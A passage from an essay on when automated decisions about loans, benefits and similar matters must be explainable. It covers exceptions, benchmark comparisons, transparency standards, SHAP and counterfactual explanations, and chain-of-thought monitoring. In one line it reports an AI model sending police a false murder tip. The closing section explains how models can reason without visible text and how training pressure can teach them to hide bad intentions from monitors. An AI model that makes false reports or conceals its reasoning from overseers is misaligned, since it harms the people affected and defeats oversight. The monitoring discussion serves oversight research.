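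Some of the committee's witnesses favoured less sweeping rules. A group from the University of Edinburgh suggested licensing critical systems that pass standardised tests, whatever their inner workings. The law professor Chris Reed thought society could sometimes accept systems that nobody can explain in advance, if the benefits were large and the losses could be compensated, but not where fundamental rights were at risk.

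The AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2017 Report* (2017), from a research centre at New York University, recommended that core public agencies, such as those responsible for welfare and criminal justice, stop using "black box" systems, among which it counts unreviewed and unvalidated systems. The institute's accompanying article, *Let’s begin by removing ‘black box’ algorithms from core public agencies*, repeats the report's minimum demand, which is that such systems be available for public auditing, testing and review. An agency might therefore be able to keep a neural network that outsiders had thoroughly audited, which would make the proposal closer to a strong presumption than to a ban.

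Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, opposes a general principle that AI must be explainable, yet supports a ban for some decisions. He argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who makes it. He would ask his daughter why she hit her brother, but she owes nobody a reason for suddenly starting to dance. A general principle would also restrict useful, low-risk tools. One of his examples is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognised cardiac arrest 93% of the time, against 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average.

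Robbins is right about where the requirement belongs, and a presumption with a suitable trigger can accommodate his point. But judging the risk is harder than he suggests. He says the emergency software cannot cause harm, because at worst it misses a cardiac arrest that the operator would have missed anyway. Yet he concedes in a footnote that operators might come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the software reports one.

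Robbins argues that machine learning should not make decisions that need explaining, such as whether to grant a loan. He reasons that an explanation is useful only if someone can tell whether the reasons in it are acceptable. But if people already know which reasons are acceptable, they can write them into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning.

But people can know a lot about how a decision should be made without being able to write the program. A lender may be sure that debt and income are relevant and that height is not, but have no idea how much weight to give a late payment from three years ago. Data can help to set the weights. It is also easier to recognise a bad reason than to list every good one beforehand. Nobody needed a complete theory of pneumonia to see something wrong with treating asthma as a good sign. Machine learning produced both that readable pneumonia model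 and the three rules that matched COMPAS, so while Robbins's catch may count against opaque models, it does not count against machine learning as such.

### What a deployer would have to do

The arguments so far support a strong presumption in favour of explainability where autonomous decisions enforce rules on people or control access to things like benefits and credit, and where failures could be grave and too rare for testing to reveal. "Explain or say why not" is enough for most decisions with smaller effects, and for open-ended choices such as hiring a head of product. A film recommendation hardly needs more than disclosure.

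A deployer should not be able to avoid the presumption by adding a person who approves whatever the software recommends. The researcher Michael Veale told the Lords committee that few highly significant decisions are fully automated, so a rule limited to full automation would miss most of the important ones. A better rule would also cover systems that advise human reviewers who rarely depart from the recommendation or lack the information to do so.

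Before using a system, a deployer under a strong presumption would have to:

- state which decisions the system will make, which rules it will apply and who authorised its use
- build or buy the best explainable alternative it can find, and test both on the same cases
- report the results for small groups as well as the average, and let an independent tester check them
- record where the training data came from
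- show that it can explain decisions to those entitled to an explanation, or apply for an exception with evidence

While the system is in use, the deployer would have to:

- save the inputs, the output and the version of the model for each decision, so that an investigator can reconstruct it
- explain individual decisions on request, and publish an account of the whole system that a competent citizen can follow
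- monitor results among different groups and look for changes in the conditions that made the system accurate
- give people an appeal to someone who has the power and the information to reverse a decision

After a mistake, an update or the end of the system's use, it would have to:

- look for other cases with the same fault and correct them without waiting for each person to appeal
- test a substantially changed model again before relying on it
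- keep the records for as long as people can challenge the decisions
- accept that it will normally lose a dispute if it has destroyed the records needed to settle it

Some of these duties come from proposals already described. Rudin proposed the comparison with an explainable alternative, Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed the stored data and the penalty for missing records, and AI Now called for testing before release, monitoring afterwards and better records of training data. The duty to look for similar cases responds to Robodebt, where successful appeals left the unlawful rule in place.

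An exception would remove the duty to explain individual decisions but little else on the list. A deployer that cannot say why its model refused someone can still say who approved the model, how often it is wrong and where to appeal. The deployer would also have to reapply for the exception after a fixed period, because an explainable alternative that once performed badly might have become good enough.

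### Whether the presumption would delay better tools

Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that demanding explanations could lead companies to use worse systems because they are easier to explain or defend in court. The extra work could also put smaller companies at a disadvantage. While a deployer gathers evidence, the existing practice continues without anyone having to prove that it works well.

Requiring explanations can do serious harm. Suppose the women a health service screens have 1,000 breast cancers a year, and AI would improve detection as much as it did in the Swedish trial. If the software were delayed by a year, radiologists would miss about 67 cancers they could have found at screening. A rule that kept out software like this until someone could fully explain its scores would be hard to defend.

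But the Swedish researchers produced the kind of evidence a deployer needs to meet its burden. A strong presumption should therefore leave room for trials, since a deployer might otherwise need approval before it could collect the evidence required for approval. A lender could run its opaque model in the background while the scorecard made the decisions, then compare the model's predictions with what borrowers did. It would learn nothing this way about applicants the scorecard refused, so it might also need a small, supervised trial. Where an explainable system performs equally well, as the three rules did in Florida, choosing it need not involve much delay.

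The objection that the presumption favours existing practice is stronger when existing practice is also opaque. If loan officers have been refusing people on a hunch, a presumption that applied only to software would favour their hunches over the software. Because the duty to give reasons belongs to the decision, as Robbins points out, the loan officers should have to give reasons too. Until they do, the lender should compare its software with their actual practice, not with an ideal official who explains everything. Even then, it counts against the software that a single model can repeat the same mistake in every branch of the bank.

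Smaller companies would need help with the costs. If many lenders buy the same model, its supplier could run the tests once and share the results. Each lender would then check that its borrowers are similar to those in the tests. Rudin suggests that governments or charities could pay a lump sum for an interpretable model and release it to the public, which would spare small organisations from building their own.

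Even with these measures, a strong presumption would sometimes keep a good system out of use for months or years. That delay would be justified more often in welfare or criminal justice than in medicine. A faulty benefits system can run for years, as Robodebt did, and the people it harms cannot opt out. In medicine, patients can die because of a delay, but researchers can often measure whether a tool helps patients, so a good tool has a realistic way to overcome the presumption.

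## When an unexplained system may be allowed and on what conditions

Deployers who want to use an opaque system despite a strong presumption against it usually cite accuracy, speed, cost, secrecy or the risk that people will game the system. Most of these reasons justify less than they seem to. For example, a need for secrecy may justify withholding an explanation from certain people, but it rarely justifies having no explanation at all.

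### What interpretable models lose in accuracy

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) states the conventional view that simple models are often less accurate on complex tasks. Rudin disagrees, and the three rules that matched the accuracy of COMPAS are well-known evidence for her side. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey she wrote with colleagues, describes the existence of simple but accurate models for so many real datasets as almost magical.

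*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), one of the larger comparisons now available, tested 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets that have one row per case, like a spreadsheet. One of the 16 was the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which is related to the readable pneumonia model. An EBM learns a separate curve for each input, reads a score off each curve and adds the scores up, so a lender can see how much a late payment counted. The table compares the EBM's results on three datasets with those of the best opaque model and of a linear model, which is simpler than an EBM.

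| Task | EBM | Best opaque model | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting default by 30,000 credit card customers (higher is better) | 0.784 | 0.788 | 0.745 |
| Rating 1,000 German credit applicants (higher is better) | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.780 |
| Predicting the noise of an aircraft wing section (error, lower is better) | 1.94 | 1.07 | 4.74 |

The credit scores use the same measure as the pneumonia scores. On the credit card data, out of every thousand pairs of good and bad customers, the best opaque model would rank about four more correctly. On the German data, its lead is smaller than the variation between test splits, which was about 0.02. But on wing noise, the EBM's error was 80% larger.

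A likely reason for the difference is that repayment depends partly on things no application form contains, such as a later illness, so all the models soon reach the same ceiling. The noise of a wing follows physical laws in which the inputs interact in complicated ways, and a more flexible model can keep improving. (Nobody owes the wing an explanation.)

Opaque models have improved a lot since then. The leaders are now "tabular foundation models", which typically train on huge numbers of artificial tables and can then make predictions about a new table without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, end of October 2026) reprints the TabArena leaderboard, which uses Elo ratings, as chess does. A model with a 400-point lead should win about ten times out of eleven (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). Linear models have 988 points, the best EBM entry has 1,254, LightGBM, a popular opaque method,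 has 1,410, and the leader, Kumo-Tabular, has 1,957. Kumo-Tabular should therefore beat the EBM on about 98 datasets out of 100.

Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins, not by how much. The leaderboard also shows that, averaged over the datasets, the best method's error is 21% below the EBM's, 17% below LightGBM's and 4% below Kumo-Tabular's. On the credit card data in 2025, the gap for the EBM was only about 2%. It may have grown, since the current leaders did not exist when Erickson and colleagues ran their tests.

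A lender therefore has to run the comparison on its own loans rather than rely on averages. It should test on loans made after those in the training data, because it will use the model on future applicants. TabArena deliberately leaves out data that need this kind of test. BeyondArena, another benchmark that Cheng and colleagues report, includes such data. The opaque leaders are well ahead of linear models there too, but the benchmark has no EBM entry. Neither benchmark covers the asthma problem, in which using the model changes the outcomes it predicts.

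The lender should also compare the opaque model with a strong interpretable one. On one of the seven datasets in *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scored only 0.358, but XNNTab itself, a neural network designed to be interpretable, scored 0.955, close to an opaque model's 0.974. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions, which include most decisions about loans. A deployer that has tried only one scorecard has therefore not shown that interpretable models fall short. Trying more takes time, particularly because the methods that search for the simplest models were much slower to train.

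### Different models with the same accuracy

Two models that each judge 80% of loan applicants correctly can disagree about anywhere from none of the applicants, if they are wrong about the same people, to 40% of them, if their errors don't overlap. In the invented test of 1,700 loans, the opaque model and the scorecard were only 1 percentage point apart in accuracy, but they disagreed on 171 loans, about a tenth of the total.

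Near-ties like this are common because inputs overlap. People with large debts also tend to have missed payments, so one model can rely mainly on debts and another on missed payments, and both will predict about equally well. When data are limited and outcomes depend heavily on chance, no test can show which is better. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

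Rudin concludes that if a great many models are about equally accurate, at least one of them is probably simple. The wing data show that this is not guaranteed, but the likelihood is a good reason to look for a simple model before granting an exception.

Lazar points out that engineers may choose arbitrarily among models that perform about equally well but have very different effects on particular people. If an equally accurate model would have approved a loan applicant, the lender can't tell her that accuracy required refusing her. Greater accuracy may justify using an opaque model, but it doesn't justify refusing her. One remedy is to run several equally good models and have a person decide the cases where their results differ.

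### Agents with no interpretable rival

An agency that wants a language model agent to handle benefit appeals cannot make this kind of comparison, because no scorecard can do the same work. The agent would work from letters, scanned forms and records of phone calls, and might decide to ask a claimant's doctor for more information. The agency has to compare the agent with a person, a narrower system or no automation.

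If the alternative is a person, the agency should give the person and the agent the same appeals and compare their delays and the quality of their reasons as well as their errors. It should also count other mistakes the agent makes while handling an appeal, because an error rate for appeals would not include them. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, sent the police a false tip about a murder, which even a clerk who decides an appeal badly is unlikely to do.

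A narrower system could use the language model only to extract the claimant's income, dates of work and household members from the letters. An ordinary program would then apply the published rules. The extraction would still be opaque, but the claimant could see the completed form and correct it. She might lose out if her circumstances did not fit the form, so some appeals would still need a person. If this arrangement handled the other appeals nearly as well as the agent, the agency would have little reason to let the agent decide them.

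Sometimes nobody would do the work without the agent, as when an agency wants to search millions of old records and could never hire enough people to do it. Allowing an unexplained agent is much easier to justify if it is looking for people who never claimed money they were entitled to than if it is looking for people to accuse of fraud. A person missed by the search for unclaimed money is no worse off than before, but a mistake in the fraud search can put an innocent person under investigation.

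### Criteria that people could game

Lazar accepts that some systems may have to keep their workings secret to function. If businesses knew exactly how a search engine ranks pages, they could push useless pages to the top. He does not estimate how much damage disclosure would do, and the damage must vary greatly from one ranking criterion to another.

Telling people about a criterion can lead them to improve. A borrower who learns that her debts are too high can pay some of them off and become a safer borrower. But if a lender reveals that people who apply after midnight default more often, risky borrowers will apply at noon. They will be no safer, and the lender will have lost a useful signal. Some criteria can't be gamed because applicants can't change them. A lender that marks a graduate down for her college can tell her so without risking manipulation, since she can't go back and attend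 a different one.

A deployer that wants an exception on this ground should have to identify the criterion to a regulator and show both how people could manipulate it and that manipulating it would not improve the outcome. It should disclose everything else. A tax authority, for instance, can say that it looks for undeclared income without publishing the amount that triggers an investigation. If a criterion would become worthless once people knew about it, the deployer should also ask whether it was ever a fair basis for the decision. For example, the hour at which someone applies for a loan has little to do with whether they deserve it.

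### Secrets and who may hear them

A criterion that should be kept from applicants can still be disclosed to other people. Lazar argues that the public's representatives can receive explanations on its behalf. His example is an army that uses AI against an enemy. Nobody expects the army to explain its decisions to the enemy, but because it acts in its citizens' name and with their resources, it should explain them to elected representatives in a secure setting. He considers this demand no weaker than the demand for explanations elsewhere.

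The same approach could work for fraud detection or commercial secrets, with a court or regulator hearing the explanation in confidence. The EU's highest court has taken a similar approach to trade secrets. The deployer would have to say what harm would result from giving the explanation to a particular audience, and would still owe it to any audience that could hear it without causing that harm.

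Confidential disclosure solves only the problem of secrecy. If an army cannot interpret its own targeting model, it can explain the model's decisions no better to a committee in private than to the public. The committee would also need its own experts, and voters would have to trust its account of what it heard.

It also does not help the people the decision was about. Lazar describes those harmed by the army's decisions as adversaries, but that leaves out a family whose house the software mistakes for a weapons store. Such a family has a strong claim to know what happened, and nobody on the committee represents them.

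### Decisions that cannot wait

A gun that defends a ship against missiles has to fire before anyone could read an explanation. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that users of such weapons need to be able to predict their behaviour rather than explain it. A sailor who knows when the gun will and won't work correctly can use it responsibly without understanding its design. On this view, explanations mainly help designers and the engineers who investigate unwanted behaviour. Wood also worries that explainability may make users less careful with a system.

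But as Wood describes them, these guns mostly respond to an object's speed and heading. Their designers can state the rules in advance, so the guns do not need an exception. Programs such as those that have beaten human pilots in simulated dogfights are harder cases, because some of their decisions are almost certainly opaque. Wood finds them acceptable because mistaken targets are much less likely in a fight between jets. In more confused situations, predictability would have to come from testing, and tests are a poor guide to conditions they did not include.

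A decision made too quickly to be explained beforehand should still be explained afterwards. A bank may have to block a suspicious card payment within a second, but the next day it can tell the customer why and release the payment if the block was a mistake. The need for speed is usually a reason to act without waiting for a person, and seldom a reason to prefer an opaque model, since a scorecard runs at least as fast as a neural network.

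A deployer that uses an unexplained system because decisions are urgent should have to show that waiting would do more harm than acting wrongly, and should prefer actions that it can undo. Mortgage decisions would not qualify, because they don't need to be made in a fraction of a second.

### Decisions too small to explain

Few people would want a company to spend money explaining why its filter put an advertisement in the spam folder. Abiri similarly reserves public rule-making for systems that significantly affect speech, opportunities or legal outcomes, and thinks publication and registration may be enough for other systems.

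Companies can exaggerate the cost of explaining decisions by counting explanations that nobody will request. In an invented example, a company makes a million decisions a year, one person in 500 asks for reasons, and each answer takes $30 of staff time. The answers cost $60,000 a year, or 6 cents per decision, on top of the cost of building a system that can produce them.

The stakes also have to be low for all the decisions combined. A platform could therefore reasonably decline to explain why it hid one post, but not how its ranking system works.

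### Conditions on an exception

An exception should come with conditions that do part of the work explanations would have done. None of them does all of it.

| Condition | What it replaces | What it cannot replace |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Some of the knowledge of where the system would fail, by restricting it to cases like those in its tests | Knowledge of hidden faults within those cases |
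| Expiry date | The need for critics to prove that the exception is out of date | Monitoring while the exception lasts |
| Independent testing | Inspection of the system's reasons, as evidence that it usually decides well | Grounds for any particular decision |
| Records | An official's memory of what happened and who was responsible | The operative reason, if nobody can work it out from the records |
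| Human appeal with power to reverse | The chance to dispute the system's reasons, because a person decides the case afresh | Help for people who cannot tell that they should appeal |
| Compensation | Proof of carelessness, which is hard to produce without reasons | Lost liberty or health, or money for people who never learn of the mistake |

Exceptions should expire because explainable alternatives may catch up, and the field moves fast. None of the top ten models on the TabArena leaderboard in October 2026 was among the 16 that Erickson and colleagues tested in 2025.

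Records are useful even when nobody can interpret the model. Lazar wants an audit trail that runs from each decision to whoever made it, then to whoever authorised them, and eventually to the public. A deployer can keep such a trail for any system. It would show, for instance, that a contractor had changed a benefits rule without permission.

Appeals need particular care because the reviewer has no stated reasons to check. She should reach her own decision before she sees the system's. Warning her that the system makes mistakes is probably not enough. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues that Buijsman cites, people told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and people told that it was 60% accurate still agreed 75% of the time.

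Abiri adds that appeals should have short, published deadlines, that silence should not count as a refusal, and that reviewers should have a guaranteed right to the information they need, including material about the model. He also wants a public register of appeals, their results and any rule changes that followed. The register would let outsiders see whether appeals ever succeed, which matters because organisations can gain approval with review procedures that change very little.

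The deployer should compensate any claimant who shows that the system's decision was wrong and what loss it caused her. She should not also have to prove fault, because she can hardly show that the deployer was careless if she cannot find out why the system refused her. This rule would also give the deployer a financial reason to keep looking for a system it can explain.

### Leaving the difficult decisions to people

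Buijsman suggests giving opaque systems jobs that require no exception, or a much smaller one. He advises keeping the system's output well away from the decision that someone will have to explain. One hospital system, for example, suggests possible diagnoses and tests that would reduce the uncertainty, rather than predicting whether a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor then decides from the test results and can explain the diagnosis without mentioning the software.

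In another of his examples, a radiologist and an AI system read breast scans independently, and a woman has further tests if either finds something suspicious. This arrangement improved detection and saved a second radiologist's time.

His third example is a health insurer whose software scores claims and automatically pays those that score high enough. An employee examines the others without help from the software, knowing only that they are complicated. The insurer also pays a sizeable share of these, and every rejection comes from a person who can give reasons for it.

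The insurer's system makes autonomous decisions only in the claimant's favour. That is sensible for many benefits and refunds, but it would not work for a kidney queue or a job vacancy, where accepting one person means turning down another. The software also makes people wait longer if it does not approve their claims. If it passed claims from one ethnic group to staff more often than claims from other groups, the rejection letters would not show it, so the insurer would need to compare waiting times. The hospital has a similar problem, because the doctor can explain the tests she ordered but not why the software failed to suggest another one.

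Buijsman advises against asking a person to approve the system's answer. He cites an experiment with 758 business consultants, some of whom used GPT-4. On a problem for which the model lacked important context, those who used it gave answers 23% worse than those who worked without it. Consultants who had received brief training in using it did even worse. GPT-4 is long out of date, but people are probably still tempted to copy plausible answers from newer models.

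### What to tell people when there are no reasons to give

When an opaque system decides against someone, the deployer must still give that person some information. Abiri would set out the principles he wants published in a plain-language rulebook, along with the factors that predictably affect decisions and a log of changes. The rulebook would supply much of what the public needs to judge the system as a whole, and it would help people plan, but it cannot show that the system followed the rules in a particular case.

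Abiri also wants letters that connect the result to the listed factors. But a deployer with an exception may have needed it because it cannot make that connection. If it writes such a letter anyway, it risks repeating what Earnest's staff allegedly did with their drop-down menu.

In an honest letter, the company would say that software made the decision and that it does not know which factors were decisive. It would list the information the software used, so that the applicant could correct any mistakes, and say how often decisions of this kind turn out to be wrong. It would also tell her how to have a person decide her case again.

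## Which reasons to give to whom and how to produce them

A deployer that can explain its system still has to decide what to tell each audience. A refused borrower, the employee who hears her appeal and the regulator who inspects the lender will use an explanation differently, so a document written for one may be useless to the others.

### What each recipient does with the reasons

The decision subject needs to check the facts about her, dispute the decision and find out what would change it. An operator, who supervises a system while it works, needs to know when to step in. Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of a partly self-driving car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. The driver needs to learn at once that the car has not recognised the cyclist, so she can brake. The detailed record that investigators need after a crash would only distract her.

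Before anyone relies on a system, a safety certifier has to judge how it will behave in conditions that may not have arisen yet. A court has to decide what happened in one case and who is responsible. In a major lawsuit, the court may need the source code and training data, although Beaudouin and colleagues note that source code explains little in most other situations. The public has to decide whether to allow such systems and under what rules.

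### Levels of transparency

The engineers' association IEEE (2022) has turned a similar list into a technical standard, IEEE 7001. It uses the five groups that Winfield listed in his Robohub article, from users to the wider public. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which rates a system separately for each group on a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Each level requires a feature that an assessor can look for. The table abridges two of the scales, as they apply to robots.

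| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that says how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during the accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual, or a simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and movements |
| 3 | An answer to "Why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that also includes high-level decisions |
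| 4 | An answer to "What would you do if …?" | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

For investigators, each level includes the ones below it, but for users the levels are separate features, and a designer could provide a simulation instead of a manual.

The step from level 3 to level 4 for investigators matters most to the safety argument. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, investigators could learn from the simple recorders in driverless cars what went wrong but not why. In Tempe, Uber's engineers could supply the missing reasons because they had written the rules.

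The lowest level of the scale for the public requires a robot to identify itself as a machine. Certifiers start with documents showing how the maker tested the system, and at higher levels may need source code and details of the training data. Lawyers get evidence about the company, such as its quality controls and its assessment of ethical risks.

Designers can also use the scales to decide what a new product needs. Winfield and colleagues imagine a company planning a cleaning robot for hospitals. The company chooses level 3 for investigators and says it will not go higher because the robot has only a few behaviours and does not learn, a reason that a lender could not give if its model learns.

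A product needs to reach only level 1 for a single group to comply with the standard, so a robot with a good manual and no recorder would pass. Winfield and colleagues accept that it would be misleading to call a product "compliant" without giving its level for each group. The standard leaves designers to work out how to produce the reasons, and some of the higher levels called for techniques that were still experimental in 2021.

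A refused borrower does not fit neatly into any of the groups. The draft covers loan software, but the users of that software are the bank's staff, and the scale for the public is mostly about recognising machines and knowing what data they collect.

### Six things to tell a refused applicant

ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, was written with people like her in mind. It describes six types of explanation. For a refused loan, they would tell her:

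- *rationale*: why the lender refused her
- *responsibility*: who built and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review
- *data*: what information about her the system used, and where it came from
- *fairness*: what the lender does to prevent bias, and whether it treated similar applicants in the same way
- *safety and performance*: how accurate and reliable the system is
- *impact*: what the decision could mean for her, and how the lender has considered the wider effects

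Most of these types of explanation cover both the process, such as how the lender tests for bias, and the outcome, such as whether an applicant of another ethnicity with the same finances would have got the loan. The ICO does not expect every letter to contain all six types, and suggests that people often need the impact explanation before the decision.

That flexibility is sensible, but a lender could abuse it by writing at length about its bias tests, accuracy and concern for society without telling the applicant anything she could use. A refusal letter should start with the rationale, the data and the contact for a review, because she needs them to contest the decision.

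### Why a reviewer needs more than a cause

Suppose a manager shortlists a job candidate, but the company's software ranks her low. Unless the software gives reasons for the ranking, he cannot tell whether it is biased against her or reflects something he missed, for example that people with her mix of qualifications tend to leave quickly for better jobs.

Some philosophers argue that he then cannot take full responsibility for the result. If he trusts the software with good reason and it has marked the candidate down for being a Black woman, he knows that he is rejecting her but cannot know that he is discriminating against her. They add that the software is pointless when it agrees with him, and that when it disagrees he can only choose a side arbitrarily.

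This overstates the problem. When two independent judges agree, both can be more confident. And if the software had been right in nine out of ten past disagreements, following it would not be arbitrary. But the manager still would not know whether this was one of the cases it gets wrong, and he would have nothing to tell the candidate except that the software is usually right.

The same philosophers point out that knowing what caused the ranking may not be enough. Suppose the manager learns that the software would have recommended the candidate if her mother had not bribed a university to admit her. The software might have counted the bribe against her character, or only used it to cancel the credit she would otherwise get for her degree. The manager could agree with one of these reasons and not the other. He needs to know which facts the software relied on, which way each one counted and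 how heavily. He can then check the facts against her file and decide whether he would weigh them differently.

### Reading the formula

How much of this a deployer can provide depends on the system. In an invented example, a lender uses the following formula, with income and debt in thousands of dollars:

score = 2 × income − 3 × late payments − debt

Applicants need at least 40 points. A woman with an income of $30,000, four late payments and $12,000 of debt scores 60 − 12 − 12 = 36, so the lender refuses her.

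The formula is an interpretable model, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) states that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. The employee who hears her appeal can redo the sum. A certifier can also work out what would happen to people who have never applied. One late payment counts against an applicant as much as $1,500 less income, so someone with the same debt and an income of $100,000 would pass even with 49 late payments, which the lender would probably want to know before using the formula.

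Reading the formula does not show why a late payment lowers the score by 3 points and not 2, or whether past borrowers' behaviour supports that number. Reading it also helps less if an opaque model supplies the inputs, for example by counting late payments from bank statements.

### Dividing up the score

Feature attribution divides the difference between two scores among the inputs. The lender might compare the applicant with a reference applicant who scores 51 and has an income of $32,000, one late payment and $10,000 of debt. Her lower income accounts for 4 points of the 15-point gap, her extra late payments for 9 and her extra debt for 2.

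This is easy because each input affects the score separately. In more complex models the inputs interact, and the answer depends on the order in which one replaces the reference applicant's values with the real ones. The usual solution is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and was originally a way to share a group's winnings among its members. It averages an input's effect over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee's method, called SHAP, uses it to explain models. The contribution of input i is

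φ(i) = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that does not include i, and s is the number of inputs in S. The sum runs over every such set. The score v(S) uses the applicant's values for the inputs in S and the reference values for the rest. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, and the second is the change in the score when i joins S. SHAP normally averages over many people instead of using one reference applicant.

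Suppose the lender also deducted 6 points from anyone with both more than three late payments and more than $11,000 of debt. The applicant would score 30, and the gap would grow to 21. Whichever of the two inputs came later in the order would trigger the deduction. Each comes later in half of the orders, so each accounts for 3 of the 6 points, and the split becomes 4, 12 and 5.

A computer has to calculate only eight scores for three inputs, but it would need about 70 trillion for the 46 inputs of the pneumonia models. In practice, programs therefore estimate the values from a sample.

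Lundberg and Lee show that only Shapley values meet three conditions. The contributions must add up to the whole score, a missing input must get no credit, and an input's credit must not fall when the model changes in a way that makes that input matter more. But these conditions do not determine whom to compare the applicant with. If the lender chose someone who had only just passed, with an income of $30,000, two late payments and $14,000 of debt, the applicant's debt would count 2 points in her favour, although it counted 2 points against her when she was compared with the original reference applicant. Both attributions are correct, so a deployer could choose which facts to blame by changing the reference. It should therefore choose the reference in advance and publish it.

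Attribution also explains the score, which is not quite the same as explaining the decision. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives an example in which three inputs produce a score of 22 against a threshold of 1. Removing the input with the largest share, 10 points, would lower the score to 2 and leave the decision unchanged. Attributing the decision instead does not fully solve the problem. The other two inputs would then share the credit equally, and only changing both would reverse the decision. In another of the paper's examples, two inputs also share the credit equally, but changing either one would be enough. An applicant told that her refusal was half due to income and half due to debt would not know whether she had to fix one or both.

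Attribution is more useful to people who look at many decisions at once. If a lender's compliance staff ran it on thousands of refusals, they could see that a factor such as a college's default rate kept appearing, and ask whether it should count.

### Finding a change that would be enough

A counterfactual explanation would tell the refused applicant that she would have passed with $2,000 more income, $4,000 less debt or two fewer late payments. (One fewer would have left her on 39.)

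Late payments account for 9 of the 15 points between her and the reference applicant, but she cannot undo them. Debt accounts for only 2 points, yet paying off $4,000 may be the one change she can manage. The attribution measures how she differs from the reference applicant, but to find the easiest remedy, she needs to know what would gain her 4 points and how hard each option would be for her.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, find such changes by minimisation. Let x be the applicant's real data, x′ an altered version, f the model and y′ the score she needs. A computer looks for the x′ that minimises

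λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part is a penalty for missing the target score, and d is the distance between the altered data and the real data. The program increases λ, the weight on the penalty, until the altered data score close enough to the target. To calculate the distance, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each input k by how much that input typically varies between people, and add up the results:

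d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the typical distance of people's values from the median. Measuring distance this way tends to produce explanations that change only a few inputs, which makes them easier to follow.

Suppose the MAD is $8,000 for income, $5,000 for debt and 1 for late payments. The distances are then 0.25 for the extra income, 0.8 for the lower debt and 2 for the fewer late payments, so the program suggests more income. That is poor advice for a nurse on a fixed pay scale. The formula treats a change in income as small if incomes vary a lot between people, however hard it would be for her to raise her own. Wachter and colleagues recognise that several counterfactuals may be more helpful than the nearest one. Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest giving each input a penalty for changing it, which can be infinite for things a person cannot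 change.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues also use a search that replaces inputs with standard values, such as the average, to find the smallest sets of inputs that reverse the decision. If the lender used the reference applicant's values, it would find that replacing either her income or her late payments alone would reverse the decision. Replacing her debt alone would raise her score only to 38, so the search would not list debt by itself, even though paying off a little more would get her the loan. Fernández-Loría and colleagues accept that average values may satisfy a manager but not an applicant who wants to know how to get approved.

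A counterfactual that is useless as advice may still help her contest the refusal. If two of the four late payments are the bank's mistake, she now knows that correcting them would reverse the decision.

Counterfactuals can reveal discrimination but cannot rule it out. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. They then looked for changes to each student's data that would have produced an average prediction. For the Black students in their examples, these included changing their race to white. The white students' changes did not involve race, even though the same network used it to predict their grades.

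The method also treats inputs as if they were independent. If the applicant takes a second job that brings in $2,000 but requires a $5,000 car loan, her score falls to 35. The advice is good only while the lender keeps the same formula and pass mark, so the lender should state in the letter how long it will honour them.

### What a language model writes down

A language model that assesses applications from letters and bank statements may have no short list of inputs to vary. But it might write in its reasoning that two late payments fell in a month when the applicant was in hospital, so it gave them less weight. The hiring manager needed this kind of account because it names each fact and describes its role in the decision.

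*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions for overseeing a model through its written reasoning. Complex tasks must require the model to write out its reasoning. People must be able to read the text. The text must match what the model computed, which has to be tested separately. A monitor must be able to catch harmful behaviour in it. The text must also reveal more than the model's actions do.

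Models can increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. In *Think Fast*, Gould and Ward (2026) tested models this way on more than 30,000 questions. GPT-5.5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person a little over three minutes, and the length of task that models can complete at that rate has doubled roughly every year. A clerk could check a simple loan form in three minutes, so for small decisions a model may already be able to do much of the work without any of it appearing in the text. Newer models' reasoning may be even harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in how well GPT-6 Astra's reasoning can be monitored, while Google described Gemini 4 Argon's as harder to monitor than that of earlier models but still legible and informative.

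A deployer may not be able to see a model's full reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), in May 2026 OpenAI gave customers only summaries, and some of Anthropic's models left the reasoning out by default. A lender with only a summary cannot check it against the original. Developers have reasons to withhold the full text, since rivals could train on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Davies and Bearman therefore propose access for qualified outsiders, which a lender could make a condition of buying the model.

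Researchers warn that penalising a model for its written reasoning can teach it to hide bad intentions instead of giving them up. A lender should therefore not train its model to produce reasoning that reads well to customers. The lender should write the customer's letter separately and keep the original reasoning for reviewers and investigators.

### Looking inside the model

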